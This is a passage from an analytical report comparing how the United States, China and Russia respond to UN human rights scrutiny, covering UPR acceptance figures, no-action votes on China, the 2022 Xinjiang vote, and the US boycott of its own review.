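Here n is the total number of observations, m is the number for each country, and ρ is the correlation between observations of the same country. Three countries, each observed for 15 years, give 45 observations. If ρ is 0.8, these contain about as much information as 45 / (1 + 14 × 0.8), or 3.7, independent observations. An estimate for great powers on security subjects would have even less information to draw on.

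Replacing the category with a continuous measure of power, such as military spending or the size of the economy, would bring in all the other states. But small and middle-sized countries would then largely determine the result, and the estimates for the United States and China would mostly extend the trend among those countries. That might be accurate if acceptance fell steadily as states grew stronger, but not if the largest powers differ in kind because they can damage the reviewing body by leaving it or because they want to lead it.

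## UPR records of the United States, China and Russia compared

There are so few great powers that reading their UPR records directly is more useful than modelling them. Most of the written replies used in the table appear in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2013) and in later reports with the same title from 2015, 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2024. UPR Info's *Responses to Recommendations* (2019) gives Russia's totals for 2018. The Geneva Centre (2024), a human rights organisation, reported the figures for Cabo Verde, an island state used here as a baseline.

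| Review | Received | Accepted in full | Accepted in part | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States 2015 | 343 | 155 (45%) | 105 (31%) | 83 (24%) |
| United States 2020 | 347 | 175 (50%) | 105 (30%) | 67 (19%) |
| China 2018 | 346 | 284 (82%) | 0 | 62 (18%) |
| China 2024 | 428 | 290 (68%) | 8 (2%) | 130 (30%) |
| Russia 2013 | 231 | 149 (65%) | 14 (6%) | 68 (29%) |
| Russia 2018 | 317 | 191 (60%) | 34 (11%) | 92 (29%) |
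| Russia 2023 | 360 | 167 (46%) | 35 (10%) | 158 (44%) |
| Cabo Verde 2023 | 205 | 115 (56%) | 6 (3%) | 84 (41%) |

Of the 130 recommendations China refused in 2024, it "rejected" 98 and "noted" 32. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China notes some proposals it broadly agrees with but is not ready to carry out, and rejects those it considers politically motivated or false.

China and Russia refused a growing share of recommendations. The United States refused slightly fewer in 2020 than in 2015, but NPR reported that it then boycotted its next review in both 2025 and 2026.

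Smaller states also vary widely. Bulgaria accepted 193 of 233 recommendations, or 83%, according to UN Geneva (2021). UPR Info's *Adoption of UPR outcomes at the 46th Session of the HRC* reports full acceptance of 76% across the 14 states reviewed in that session, including Bulgaria and the United States. The American figure of 50% is low by comparison. But Cabo Verde, with about half a million people, refused a larger share than China and almost as large a share as Russia. The totals therefore give little support to the idea that only powerful states can refuse recommendations.

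Governments can also present their totals selectively. After Russia's first review, in 2009, its deputy justice minister told the Council that Russia had approved more than 70% of the recommendations it received and partly agreed with the rest (UN Geneva 2009). UPR Info's *Russian Federation's responses to recommendations* (2009) counted 42 acceptances out of 62, or 68%, and 19 outright rejections. By that count, acceptances exceed 70% only if one leaves out five recommendations that Russia rejected during the review.

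### What an acceptance is worth

In many recommendations, states ask the country under review for nothing new. About 130 of the 428 recommendations to China in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2024) begin with the word "continue". Libya, for example, told China to "continue successful efforts to combat poverty". China refused only two of these. Without the "continue" recommendations, its acceptance rate would have been 54% instead of 68%.

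China Brief's *China's UPR* (2024) counted the states that made at least one "continue" recommendation to China: 16 in 2009, 64 in 2013, 81 in 2018 and 83 in 2024. Some of this support was a response to lobbying. *China's UPR Report Card* (Irwin 2024) quotes a Chinese diplomatic note that asked a delegation for "valuable support" and "constructive recommendations", citing the two countries' friendly relations. China Brief also reports that countries with more Chinese investment tended to make more positive recommendations.

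Smaller powers can also fill their reviews with friendly states, as Tunisia did in 2008. China's support seems to have stopped growing. New Zealand, which had earlier phrased its recommendations as encouragement to "continue", directly criticized China in 2024 over Uyghurs, Tibetans and Hong Kong.

China used the label "accepted and already implemented" mainly for recommendations from its critics. In 2024 it applied the label to 26 recommendations, all but three of them from European countries, Canada or Japan. Germany asked China to restore respect for the rule of law and political rights in Hong Kong. China accepted the recommendation and replied that the territory's National Security Law had already restored order and enabled people to enjoy their rights. China broadly rejected Western-led recommendations and accepted those of allies, as The Japan Times (2024) reported, but the label allowed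 it to count some Western criticism as accepted too.

The United States uses partial support more than China does. Counting partial acceptances, the United States accepted 81% of recommendations in 2020 and China accepted 70% in 2024. Without them, the rates were 50% and 68%. American officials also support some recommendations because they share the ideal behind them, while warning that the country "may never completely accomplish" what is literally recommended.

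### How other governments address great powers

*To see Themselves as Others see Them* (Smith 2013) examines the first reviews of the Security Council's five permanent members. The five went through the same procedure as every other state, and Smith saw this as a unique opportunity for other governments to comment on their records.

Other governments were tough on the United States. It received 228 recommendations in 2010 and classed 33 of them as national security matters. Chesney (2011) published all 33 in *Sylvester on the US Response to the Recommendations*. Cuba demanded that Washington "stop the war crimes committed by its troops abroad", and Iran called for an end to covert CIA operations. Only one of the 33 came from a NATO ally, Norway, which asked for measures against torture and ill-treatment of detainees. This fits the wider UPR data, which show that governments tend to leave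 the most sensitive subjects to a state's rivals.

Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Council that the United States would not support "politically motivated recommendations", according to UN Geneva's *Council Adopts Outcome of Universal Periodic Review on the United States* (2011). The United States still supported a request from Iran, a rival, to make anti-terrorism law consistent with human rights standards, but only insofar as this meant complying with existing US international obligations.

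China's answers in 2024 differed more sharply by country. It refused all eight American recommendations, and the UK government complained in its *UK Statement for Universal Periodic Review Adoption on China* that China had rejected every British one. It accepted all three from Russia and, according to the Permanent Mission of India, Geneva's *Statement by India under Agenda Item 6* (2024), all three from India. But the United States wanted China to release arbitrarily detained people and repeal security laws, while Russia suggested better training for judicial staff and wider use of standard Chinese in Xinjiang. China might have given the same answers if it had considered only how burdensome each recommendation was, and not which country made it.

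### Security against other subjects

Comparing security with other subjects requires rough sorting. The United States groups its answers under headings, and its "national security" heading covers detention, torture, military strikes and surveillance. For China, the nearest equivalent is a run of 22 consecutive recommendations, mostly about detention, disappearances and security laws. Russia's closest heading is "life, liberty and security of person", which combines abuses such as killings and disappearances with the death penalty, human trafficking and, in 2023, the war in Ukraine. These categories differ too much to compare the countries with each other, but they can be used to compare security with other subjects within each country.

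| Review | Security recommendations | Security: accepted in full | Security: refused | All others: accepted in full | All others: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States 2015 | 49 | 33% | 16% | 47% | 26% |
| United States 2020 | 16 | 19% | 63% | 52% | 17% |
| China 2024 | 22 | 23% | 77% | 70% | 28% |
| Russia 2013 | 13 | 62% | 38% | 65% | 29% |
| Russia 2018 | 20 | 50% | 35% | 61% | 29% |
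| Russia 2023 | 32 | 6% | 81% | 50% | 40% |

In their latest replies, all three governments refused a much larger share of security recommendations than of others. Earlier American replies do not fit this pattern. The United States refused only 3 of the 33 national security recommendations from 2010. In 2015 it refused a smaller share of security recommendations than of others, partly because the others included 30 requests connected with abolishing the death penalty, which it turned down. But in both reviews it gave only partial support to about half of the security recommendations, often endorsing a general obligation while denying that it had violated that obligation.

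The American figures for 2020 are based on only 16 recommendations, and officials chose which ones to put under the heading. The Biden administration wrote the US reply, so Donald Trump's hostility to the Council does not fully explain the high refusal rate.

The gap between Russia's acceptance of recommendations on security and on other subjects was small in 2013 and very large in 2023, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia refused every recommendation about the war, including those about children, saying the war was irrelevant to the UPR. C in the inequality had risen sharply, because Russia could hardly accept these recommendations without changing how it fought.

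China treated its security laws similarly. In 2024 it rejected ten of the eleven recommendations that referred to national security laws or the legal framework for national security, and marked the other "already implemented". FIDH's *China* (2024), a statement by an international federation of human rights groups and four partners, found that China had accepted 19 of 57 recommendations on Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. China dismissed a UN report on Xinjiang as "completely illegal and void", citing the Council's refusal to debate it.

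Yet China and Russia resisted recommendations on some ordinary subjects just as strongly. China rejected all 20 recommendations on the death penalty, FIDH found, and did not accept nine of ten on LGBTIQ+ rights. Russia's acceptance rate for recommendations on civil and political rights, campaign groups and journalists fell from 46% in 2013 to 34% in 2018 and 10% in 2023, though in 2023 it accepted all 27 recommendations on economic, social and cultural rights. Refusals cluster around recommendations that would limit punishment or political control, whether or not the government calls the subject national security.

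The figures show little about whether peer pressure works on military secrecy, because reviewers hardly raised the subject. Only one of the 428 recommendations to China concerned weapons. Samoa asked China to ratify the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and China "noted" the request and remarked in friendly terms on the wishes of states without such weapons. The figures also don't show whether great powers resist security recommendations more than small states do, since that would require sorting small states' replies in the same way.

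### Similar requests, different answers

Pairs of recommendations on the same subject help to show what a government was refusing.

| Reviewed state | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| United States 2010 | Viet Nam: close Guantánamo Bay "as President Barack Obama has promised" | Sudan: close it because conditions there "violate" human rights agreements |
| China 2024 | Canada: ensure Hong Kong "upholds its obligations" under the UN covenant on civil and political rights | Switzerland: bring Hong Kong's National Security Law "into line" with the same covenant |
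| China 2024 | Costa Rica: set norms for police use of facial recognition data | Montenegro: ensure that "mass surveillance" does not infringe on fundamental rights |
| Russia 2018 | Britain: allow human rights monitors into Crimea | Ukraine: allow them into "the occupied Crimea" |
| Russia 2018 | Peru: strengthen "the human rights perspective in the fight against terrorism" | Sweden: stop using "broad and vague" counter-terrorism laws for political charges |

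The requests about Guantánamo and Crimea were for almost the same action, but they carried different accusations. Russia had good reason to care about the wording. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2018), it offered to receive missions to Crimea under the procedures for visits to Russian territory, and any mission on those terms would have supported its claim to the peninsula.

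In the pairs on Hong Kong and counter-terrorism, the government refused the recommendation that named a law or practice it would have had to change, and accepted the one that let it say its existing policy was good enough. Peru's and Sweden's recommendations both concerned counter-terrorism, so the security subject alone does not explain the answers.

Tactful wording sometimes got a government to accept a serious request. In 2018 Russia refused Iceland's call to "end the persecution" of people perceived to be gay or bisexual, but agreed when Germany asked it to "thoroughly investigate the anti-gay persecution in Chechnya". FIDH's *Written statement on the results of the Russia's human rights review* welcomed that Russia had accepted recommendations to investigate these abuses, but regretted that it had not supported others that could have protected the victims.

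### What happened afterwards

In 2013 Russia accepted a recommendation on joining the UN convention against enforced disappearance and promised to "give close consideration" to doing so. At its 2018 review, Japan and Togo asked it to ratify the convention promptly. The Russian Federation (2018) replied that joining would be "premature", but accepted a recommendation from Mozambique and Yemen to continue considering it. Russia could therefore accept much the same recommendation at each review without ever joining.

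In 2018 Russia also accepted Kazakhstan's recommendation to continue state assistance to human rights groups. According to the United Nations, a UN expert later said the authorities had systematically dismantled such groups by labelling them "foreign agents". The expert also said the authorities had detained more than 20,000 people between February 2022 and June 2023 for taking part in peaceful anti-war protests. Amnesty International's *Item 6 Consideration of UPR reports* concluded that Russia, in its latest review, had accepted only broad recommendations "not requiring any real action".

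In its answer of 31 May 2024, China claimed that Hong Kong already fulfilled its obligations. According to Amnesty International, Hong Kong had enacted another security law with severe penalties in March, and had convicted 45 pro-democracy activists under the earlier one by the end of May. These events show that "already implemented" can mean little, though they came before China's answer and so are not evidence that it broke a new promise.

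China had also used that label in 2018 for recommendations on protecting human rights defenders. Campaign groups later documented Chinese diplomats photographing activists and journalists inside UN buildings, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Chinese Government Rejects Key Human Rights Recommendations in Latest UN Review* (2024). In 2024, China accepted a recommendation from Estonia to let civil society work with UN human rights bodies "without fear of intimidation and reprisals", although the same statement claims that China rejected every recommendation to end reprisals against people who do so. Chinese officials could accept the principle while activists continued to report intimidation.

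The United States supported closing Guantánamo after its first review and again in 2015 and 2021, but the prison was still open at the time of the third reply. Officials had said they needed to work with Congress, the courts and other countries. The prison stayed open partly because of domestic politics, and criticism from abroad gave the White House no power to overcome that obstacle.

The United States quickly carried out another recommendation. At its review on 9 November 2020, other governments urged it to return to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and it filed the papers to rejoin on 20 January 2021, President Biden's first day in office. His election explains the change far better than the review does.

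## Votes that stop scrutiny before it starts: China and its contrasts

The UPR covers every state in turn, and China at least has to answer each recommendation. UN human rights bodies can also single out one country by passing a resolution, which may call for a debate, a report or an investigation. A resolution needs only a simple majority, so the target has no veto. But if a great power gathers enough votes to defeat the resolution, it has nothing to answer.

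The inequality set out earlier gave a government two choices: comply or put up with criticism. Lobbying is a third. Suppose it costs L and lowers the chance of criticism from q to q′. For a government that will not comply, lobbying pays when

L < (q − q′) × (M + S + D)

In the earlier example of a great power without strong domestic critics, M + S + D was 4.5. If lobbying cut q from 0.8 to 0.3, it would be worthwhile as long as L was no more than 0.5 × 4.5, or 2.25. L may be small, because a rich government can often lobby with loans and contracts that it wanted to offer anyway.

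### No-action motions, 1990 to 2004

A no-action motion is a procedural vote that stops a body from considering a draft resolution. In the Commission on Human Rights, the motion passed if more members voted for it than against. Abstentions did not count, so 20 of the 53 members were enough to block the draft resolution on China in 1994 (UN Commission on Human Rights, *Situation of human rights in China*, 1994). Members could vote for such a motion without defending China's conduct.

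Western governments began proposing resolutions on China after the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. They submitted eleven between 1990 and 2004, according to the Central Tibetan Administration's *China Terminates US Resolution on Human Rights* (2004). China or a friend such as Pakistan responded with no-action motions, which passed in 1990, 1992 and 1993. The later votes were as follows.

| Year | For no action | Against | Abstained | Result |
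|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 20 | 16 | 17 | Draft blocked |
| 1995 | Tie | Tie | | Motion failed; draft then lost 20–21, with 12 abstentions |
| 1996 | 27 | 20 | 6 | Draft blocked |
| 1997 | 27 | 17 | 9 | Draft blocked |
| 1999 | 22 | 17 | 14 | Draft blocked |
| 2000 | 22 | 18 | 12 | Draft blocked |
| 2001 | 23 | 17 | 12 | Draft blocked |
| 2004 | 28 | 16 | 9 | Draft blocked |

China's opponents had 16 votes in both 1994 and 2004, while its own side grew from 20 to 28 and abstentions fell from 17 to 9. The Commission's membership rotated, so not all of this shift came from governments changing their minds, but China's gains came from the abstaining group rather than its opponents.

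The United States backed no draft resolution on China in 1991, 1998, 2002 or 2003, according to *U.N. Rights Commission Shelves Motion Criticizing China* (2004). Its mild 2004 draft welcomed wider village elections, expressed concern about restrictions on free expression and religion, and invited China to make progress. China had little to fear from it except embarrassment, but still worked to keep the Commission from voting on it.

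### One vote in 1995

China came closest to defeat on 8 March 1995. The United States had started lobbying early that time. Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, had the draft resolution on his agenda when he visited Zimbabwe, Gabon and Ethiopia in December 1994, and the head of the US delegation called Latin American capitals, according to Human Rights Watch's *Chinese Diplomacy, Western Hypocrisy and the U.N. Human Rights Commission* (1997).

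China's no-action motion failed on a tied vote. For the first time, the Commission debated China's record and voted on the draft resolution itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Bid in U.N. to Cite China on Human Rights Fails* (1995) reported that the resolution lost by 20 votes to 21. Russia had sided with the West in forcing the vote, but then voted against the resolution. If Russia had voted in favour, the resolution would have passed by 21 to 20.

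John Shattuck, who led the American lobbying in Geneva, said the result signaled that no country, however large, could block consideration of its record. China's ambassador called the draft a product of "political confrontation". In the same session, the Commission condemned Iran and Iraq with little difficulty.

China then lobbied the swing members harder. Vice-Premier Li Lanqing toured six African countries in late 1995. Five of them sat on the Commission in 1996, and all five voted with China that April. But Gabon, one of the five, had sided with China for years, so the visit did not win its vote. Human Rights Watch concedes that nobody can prove a link between each visit or aid package and each vote, and that China also wanted to weaken Taiwan's ties in Africa.

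Poland is the clearest case of vote trading. It abstained on the 1994 motion after China reportedly offered to support its bid for a Security Council seat. China repeated the offer in 1995, but a Warsaw newspaper exposed it, which made the deal too embarrassing to continue, and Poland voted against the next motion.

China's critics also weakened their own case. In 1996 France tried to broker a deal in which the West would drop the draft in return for Chinese concessions, while a $2.1 billion Airbus contract was pending. The deal collapsed when Beijing would not say when it would ratify the two main UN human rights treaties. One source told Human Rights Watch that the Clinton administration had deliberately given the draft less attention than the year before.

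Human Rights Watch argues that the threat of a resolution was effective pressure even when the resolution failed, citing the time and money China spent opposing it. But China conceded little. In February 1997 it announced that it was giving "positive consideration" to signing the two treaties, and added that the timing was for China alone to decide.

### The Xinjiang vote of 6 October 2022

For 16 years after the Council replaced the Commission, no government put a draft on China to a vote there. Then the UN human rights office published a report on Xinjiang, where China had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The office had begun drafting it in 2018. The report came out on 31 August 2022, minutes before Michelle Bachelet's term as High Commissioner for Human Rights ended, according to DW's *UN Human Rights Council against opening debate on Xinjiang* (2022). Human Rights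 Watch (2022) states that Beijing tried hard to suppress it. It is unclear how much of the delay Chinese pressure caused.

The report found that the detentions "may constitute" crimes against humanity. China gathered 28 signatures for a statement condemning the report, according to OpenGlobalRights' *The Human Rights Council's failure to protect Uyghurs in China*. The Council had not requested the report and needed to adopt a decision before it could respond. On 26 September the United States and several Western partners submitted a draft that took note of the report and asked for a debate the following March. The sponsors chose a general agenda item over the one for situations that need the Council's attention, which would have been a stronger rebuke.

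Both sides lobbied intensely. Washington sent a senior delegation to Geneva, and the sponsors offered a two-year moratorium on further drafts about China, according to The Geneva Observer's *Refusal to discuss the human rights situation in China*. China's ambassador, Chen Xu, warned that "any other developing country" could be targeted next. On 6 October the Council rejected the draft by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

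Ukraine had abstained, but the next day its ambassador asked the Council to record Ukraine as supporting the draft. The Council's president took note but let the result stand. Justice Info's *Ukraine changes mind on UN rights council vote on Xinjiang* reported that the draft would have failed by one vote even with Ukraine's support.

The motion to debate abuses in Xinjiang was only the second the Council had ever defeated, according to Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects debate on Xinjiang abuses*. Sponsors presumably count votes in advance and drop drafts they expect to lose, so the voting record understates how often powerful states avoid scrutiny.

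### Did economic ties decide it?

All ten NATO members on the Council voted for the debate, as did Finland, Japan and South Korea. The other four votes in favour came from Honduras, the Marshall Islands, Paraguay and Somalia. The first three had diplomatic relations with Taiwan rather than Beijing at the time, so they had less to lose. Of the 17 Council members in the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, only Somalia voted in favour, while twelve voted against and four abstained.

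Many commentators attributed the result to Chinese trade, loans and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. In *The West Versus Beijing*, Hendrix and Noland (2023) tested this against other explanations. They ran a model for every combination of 14 possible factors, 16,384 models in all, and estimated the probability that each factor belonged in the explanation.

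| Factor | Probability |
|---|---|
| Arms transfers from China | 0.99 |
| Liberal democracy | 0.91 |
| NATO membership | 0.56 |
| Dependence on exports to China | 0.37 |
| Belt and Road participation | 0.29 |
| Debt to China | 0.08 |

Of the 16 countries that had received Chinese arms since 2012, 13 voted against the debate and three abstained. The model's estimated chance of a vote against was 21% for a country with no Chinese arms and 57% for one that had received as many as Bolivia.

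This weakens the simplest version of the economic claim but does not refute it. Arms purchases may reflect an existing friendship, and Hendrix and Noland know of no public evidence of an explicit exchange. With so few votes and several overlapping ties, a factor can matter without showing a clear statistical effect. A Western diplomat quoted by DW called the vote a "genuinely difficult call" for some countries because of their economic ties with China.

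### Russia the next day

On 7 October the same Council voted 17 to 6, with 24 abstentions, to appoint a special rapporteur, an independent expert, to monitor human rights inside Russia. BusinessLIVE's *UN votes yes to probe alleged human rights abuses in Russia* (2022) reported that it was the first time the Council had done this to a permanent member of the Security Council. The resolution went much further than a debate, asking the expert to gather evidence for a year, including from Russians abroad, and report to both the Council and the General Assembly.

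The roll call in the UN Human Rights Council's *Situation of human rights in the Russian Federation* (2022) can be compared with the vote on Xinjiang.

| Vote on Xinjiang | For the Russia resolution | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a debate (17) | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Against (19) | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| Abstained (11) | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The critics won 17 votes on each day. The outcome depended on 13 states, seven of them African, that voted to protect China but abstained on Russia. If they had voted to protect Russia too, the resolution would have failed by 19 to 17.

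Some of those states cited non-interference or impartiality when they voted on Xinjiang. If they had consistently objected to singling out countries, they would also have opposed the Russia resolution. Côte d'Ivoire, Namibia and the United Arab Emirates, three of the 13, voted that morning to extend an expert's mandate on Afghanistan, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts Six Resolutions, Appoints Special Rapporteur* (2022). Only China and Venezuela opposed all three texts.

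Arms sales alone cannot explain the difference, because Russia was a major exporter too, and India, its largest customer, abstained on both days. China's much larger economy fits the pattern better. So does the war in Ukraine, since Russia had invaded another UN member and had already lost its Council seat over it. A great power does not always lose its protection when it goes to war, however. In 2004 Russia easily defeated a European draft on its forces' conduct in Chechnya, as Dawn's *US move to censure China fails at UN* reported. But Chechnya was inside Russia, and a government worried about its own sovereignty could excuse that war more easily than the invasion of Ukraine.

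### How the United States avoided scrutiny

In April 2005 Cuba asked the Commission to urge Washington to "authorize an impartial and independent investigation" of the detention centre at Guantánamo Bay. The Commission rejected the draft by 22 votes to 8, with 23 abstentions. The Irish Times' *Cuba fails in bid for UN Guantanamo inquiry* reports that the European Union's members on the Commission sided with the United States, on the grounds that Washington was already discussing possible visits with UN investigators. Cuba's sponsorship probably mattered too. Sudan and Zimbabwe were among the eight supporters, and Opinio Juris' *U.S. Defeats UN Human Rights Commission Resolution on Guantanamo* (2005) dismissed such votes as diplomatic showmanship.

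In June 2020, after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, African states proposed an international inquiry into police violence against people of African descent in the United States. European and other Western delegations opposed it. Larson (2020) reported in *UN condemns systemic racism* that the sponsors first removed the inquiry and then every mention of the United States by name. The Council adopted the revised text by consensus. Rights groups accused Washington of heavy lobbying, although it had left the Council two years earlier.

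Redrafting spared the United States even a recorded vote, but the new text still called for a report by the High Commissioner on systemic racism and on incidents such as Floyd's death. According to Third World Network, Human Rights Watch said this would bring American police violence under international scrutiny for the first time.

Allies protected the United States on a security issue in 2005 and on a non-security issue in 2020, so secrecy does not explain both results. China relied on a looser coalition and won by only two votes. Few governments were willing to vote for Russia.

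### China's case and the reply

Chen Xu called the Xinjiang draft an attempt to use UN bodies to interfere in China's internal affairs and "contain China", according to The Macau Post Daily's *Xinjiang-related draft decision 'intends to contain China'* (2022). China objects that Western governments politicise human rights, ignore their own abuses and confront developing countries instead of talking to them. In September 2026 its ambassador Jia Guide, speaking on behalf of 71 countries, similarly argued that each country's people should assess their own human rights and called for dialogue based on mutual respect, according to Xinhua's *China calls for improving global human rights governance* (2026).

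The charge of double standards has some force. Western governments that demanded a debate on Xinjiang had helped to stop an inquiry into the United States. But China voted for the Guantánamo investigation in 2005, so it does not always oppose scrutiny of individual countries. Its preference for dialogue is also hard to reconcile with its vote against a debate. China's supporters could answer that the debate was only a first step, and the head of one Uyghur campaign group said it could have led to an investigation.

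Human Rights Watch replied that the narrow win still hurt China. The fight drew attention to the report, and no state told the Council that it believed China's account of "vocational training" in Xinjiang. An unnamed Chinese expert quoted by Global Times also worried about the margin and predicted that the West would press the abstaining states and try again in March 2023. China's lobbying is further evidence that it cares about its standing, but the vote brought no concession on Xinjiang.

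### What governments have tried since

Since 2022 China's critics have relied mainly on joint statements, which need no majority and have no procedural effect. China's supporters often answer with their own. Dui Hua (2021) reports that 25 states signed a critical letter in the Council in 2019 and 50 signed a reply. Human Rights Watch's *Record Number of States Condemn China's Persecution of Uyghurs* (2022) reports that 50 states joined a critical statement in the General Assembly in October 2022 and 66 joined the reply.

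A year later, 51 states signed a British-led statement on Xinjiang. The number of signatories fell to 15 in October 2024, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP Welcomes Forceful Joint Statement at UNGA* (2024). Another 15 signed a broader statement on China in November 2025. In December 2026 the United States issued a statement on behalf of 13 countries, and China called its accusations groundless the next day, according to Tibetan Review's *US, 12 other countries express concern over China's worsening rights record* (2026).

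France and Germany voted for the 2022 debate but signed neither of the last two statements. Chinese pressure may be one reason. Some states may also be reluctant to join a statement led by Washington while it boycotts its own UPR. States still criticise China in the Council's general debates, as several did in mid-2026 over a new law on "ethnic unity". But four years after the Xinjiang report, Chinese Human Rights Defenders concluded that Chinese officials had faced "no serious scrutiny at the UN".

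## Refusing review: absence, withdrawal and expulsion

China needed a majority to block a debate on Xinjiang, but a government does not need any votes to stop its own UPR, because the Council postpones the review if the government sends no delegation.

### How the United States stopped attending

The United States first left the Human Rights Council in June 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, complaining of bias against Israel and of abusive governments among the members. It still took part in the UPR, filing its national report in August 2020, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, and sending a delegation that November. Under President Biden it won a new seat on the Council, for a term that ended in December 2024.

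Trump's second administration went further. On inauguration day in January 2025, the United States stopped contributing to other countries' reviews, according to C-Fam, a conservative campaign group. On 4 February Trump ordered officials to disengage from the UN Human Rights Council, where the United States no longer held a seat. In August the US mission in Geneva announced that the United States would skip its own review too.

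A State Department official told Reuters that taking part "implies endorsement" of the Council's mandate and activities, and overlooks its failure to condemn the worst violators. The official also refused to take lectures from Council members "such as Venezuela, China, or Sudan", although Venezuela's term had ended in 2022. In November 2025 the US mission accused the UN of "unrelenting bias against Israel" and of letting known violators "shield themselves from scrutiny", according to Weekly Echo's *US Refuses To Take Part In UN Review*. These objections concerned the Council itself rather than any question other states planned to ask. The first Trump administration held much the same view of the Council but still attended in 2020.

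The United States did not submit a national report or attend its review on 7 November 2025. The Council's president, Jürg Lauber, noted that the delegation was "not present in the room", Dawn reported. The Council then adopted a decision without a vote, in which it regretted the absence, called on the United States to resume cooperation, asked Lauber to keep urging it to do so, and rescheduled the review for November 2026 or sooner.

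It submitted none the following year either, and on 10 November 2026 its seats were empty again. The Council moved the review to January 2027, again without a vote. Officials put off any discussion of a stronger response until early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting.

Under the 2007 rules, the Council acts on "persistent non-cooperation" only after "exhausting all efforts" to persuade the state. AP's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026) quotes the phrase "continued non-cooperation" from the new decision. If the Council deliberately chose "continued" over "persistent", it avoided declaring that persuasion had failed.

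### Why an empty chair stops a UPR

ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun* (2026) reported that the Council holds that a review cannot go forward without representatives of the country concerned. The founding texts are less explicit. The 2006 General Assembly resolution that created the Council requires "the full involvement of the country concerned". Some American state and local officials urged the Council to complete the review without the federal government. UPR Info's *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026) opposes this on the grounds that a review without its main participant would become "a unilateral exercise" instead of a dialogue.

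UN insiders also worry that going ahead without the United States would encourage other governments to stay away, according to EconoTimes. Other critics fear that the boycott itself will encourage them. A government might well prefer a review it does not have to attend, but a postponement benefits it more because it receives no recommendations at all. The United States received 347 in 2020 and has received none in the current cycle.

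The evidence remained available even though the United States was absent. Raja (2025) noted in *UN*, a report for Third World Network, that civil society groups had already sent in 155 submissions and that the UN's summary of them stayed online, along with its compilation of expert findings. By staying away, the United States avoided other governments' questions and the duty to answer each recommendation in writing.

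Treaty bodies, by contrast, can review a state that does not attend. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, can use other information to examine a state that fails to report. It first did so in 2002 with the Gambia, which sent neither a report nor a delegation. A government that stays away loses its chance to reply, and the committee can still criticize it.

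The United States has joined that covenant and the conventions against torture and racial discrimination, so three committees could still review it even if it stopped cooperating with them. They could cover only part of what the UPR covers, because the United States has never ratified some other treaties, such as the conventions on women's and children's rights.

### Israel, Nicaragua and the question of who was first

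Israel cut off contact with the Council in 2012, after the Council ordered an investigation of Israeli settlements in the West Bank. It missed its review in January 2013 but attended a rescheduled one that October. The United States had urged it to take part, and Germany's foreign minister had reportedly warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that another absence would cause serious diplomatic damage. Soon after the review, Western governments admitted Israel to their regional group in Geneva, which it had long wanted to join. The prospect of membership, as well as the risk of diplomatic damage, therefore gave Israel reason to return.

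Nicaragua dropped out at a later stage. It presented its report in November 2024 and heard recommendations from states in every region. In February 2025, a day after UN experts published a severe report on its government, it announced that it was leaving the Council. It then did not reply to the recommendations or attend the meeting due to adopt the outcome. The Council has postponed the adoption three times, most recently to its 65th session in mid-2027, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups. Because Nicaragua left after the dialogue, its critics can use the published recommendations, though without the government's answers.

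| State | What it missed | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cabo Verde, 2008 | National report | Delegation attended; review went ahead |
| Israel, 2013 | January session | Reviewed in October |
| Nicaragua, from 2025 | Reply to recommendations and adoption of the outcome | Adoption postponed three times |
| United States, 2025 and 2026 | National report and two sessions | Review postponed twice, now to January 2027 |

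These differences explain why press accounts disagree about whether the United States was the first state to refuse. Dawn called Israel the only previous no-show, which is correct if refusing means missing a scheduled session. Human Rights Watch's *US Skips UN Periodic Rights Review* (2025) stated that no member state had ever gone unreviewed, which is also correct because Israel was eventually reviewed. The United States is the first to miss two sessions, as NPR reported.

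ABC News and ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026) called the United States the first to "fully" shun or ignore the process, which is slightly premature because the fourth cycle is not over. Lane and Storey distinguish non-cooperation, in which a state skips some of its duties in a cycle, from withdrawal, in which it skips the whole cycle. They classify the United States' conduct as withdrawal, though that could still change if it attends in January. The Reuters story added that the United States was on course to be the first country not to deliver a report, but this overlooks Cabo Verde, unless its delegation's oral presentation counts as one.

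### Russia: expelled but still under review

Russia lost its place in two human rights bodies after invading Ukraine in February 2022. On 7 April the UN General Assembly suspended it from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions, and Russia announced that it was giving up its seat. It could no longer vote in the Council but remained subject to review. The Council created a special rapporteur on Russia six months later, and Russia attended its Universal Periodic Review in November 2023.

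Russia's exit from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation that oversees the European Court of Human Rights, had larger effects. Russia gave notice on 15 March 2022, and the other members expelled it the next day. The court can hear complaints only about Russian conduct up to 16 September 2022, so Russians can no longer ask it to order their government to pay compensation for later abuses. The court still decides older cases, and in July 2025 it held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down a Malaysian airliner in 2014. But under a June 2022 law, Russia does not carry out judgments that took effect after 15 March 2022. In 2025 it also decided to leave the European convention against torture, whose inspectors could visit its prisons.

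UN treaty bodies can still review Russia and hear complaints from individuals there, but they cannot enforce their findings, and the UN special rapporteur on Russia has to work from outside the country. Outsiders therefore still know a good deal about Russian abuses but have fewer ways to obtain a remedy for the victims. States also leave arms control agreements, but leaving frees them from weapons limits as well as scrutiny.

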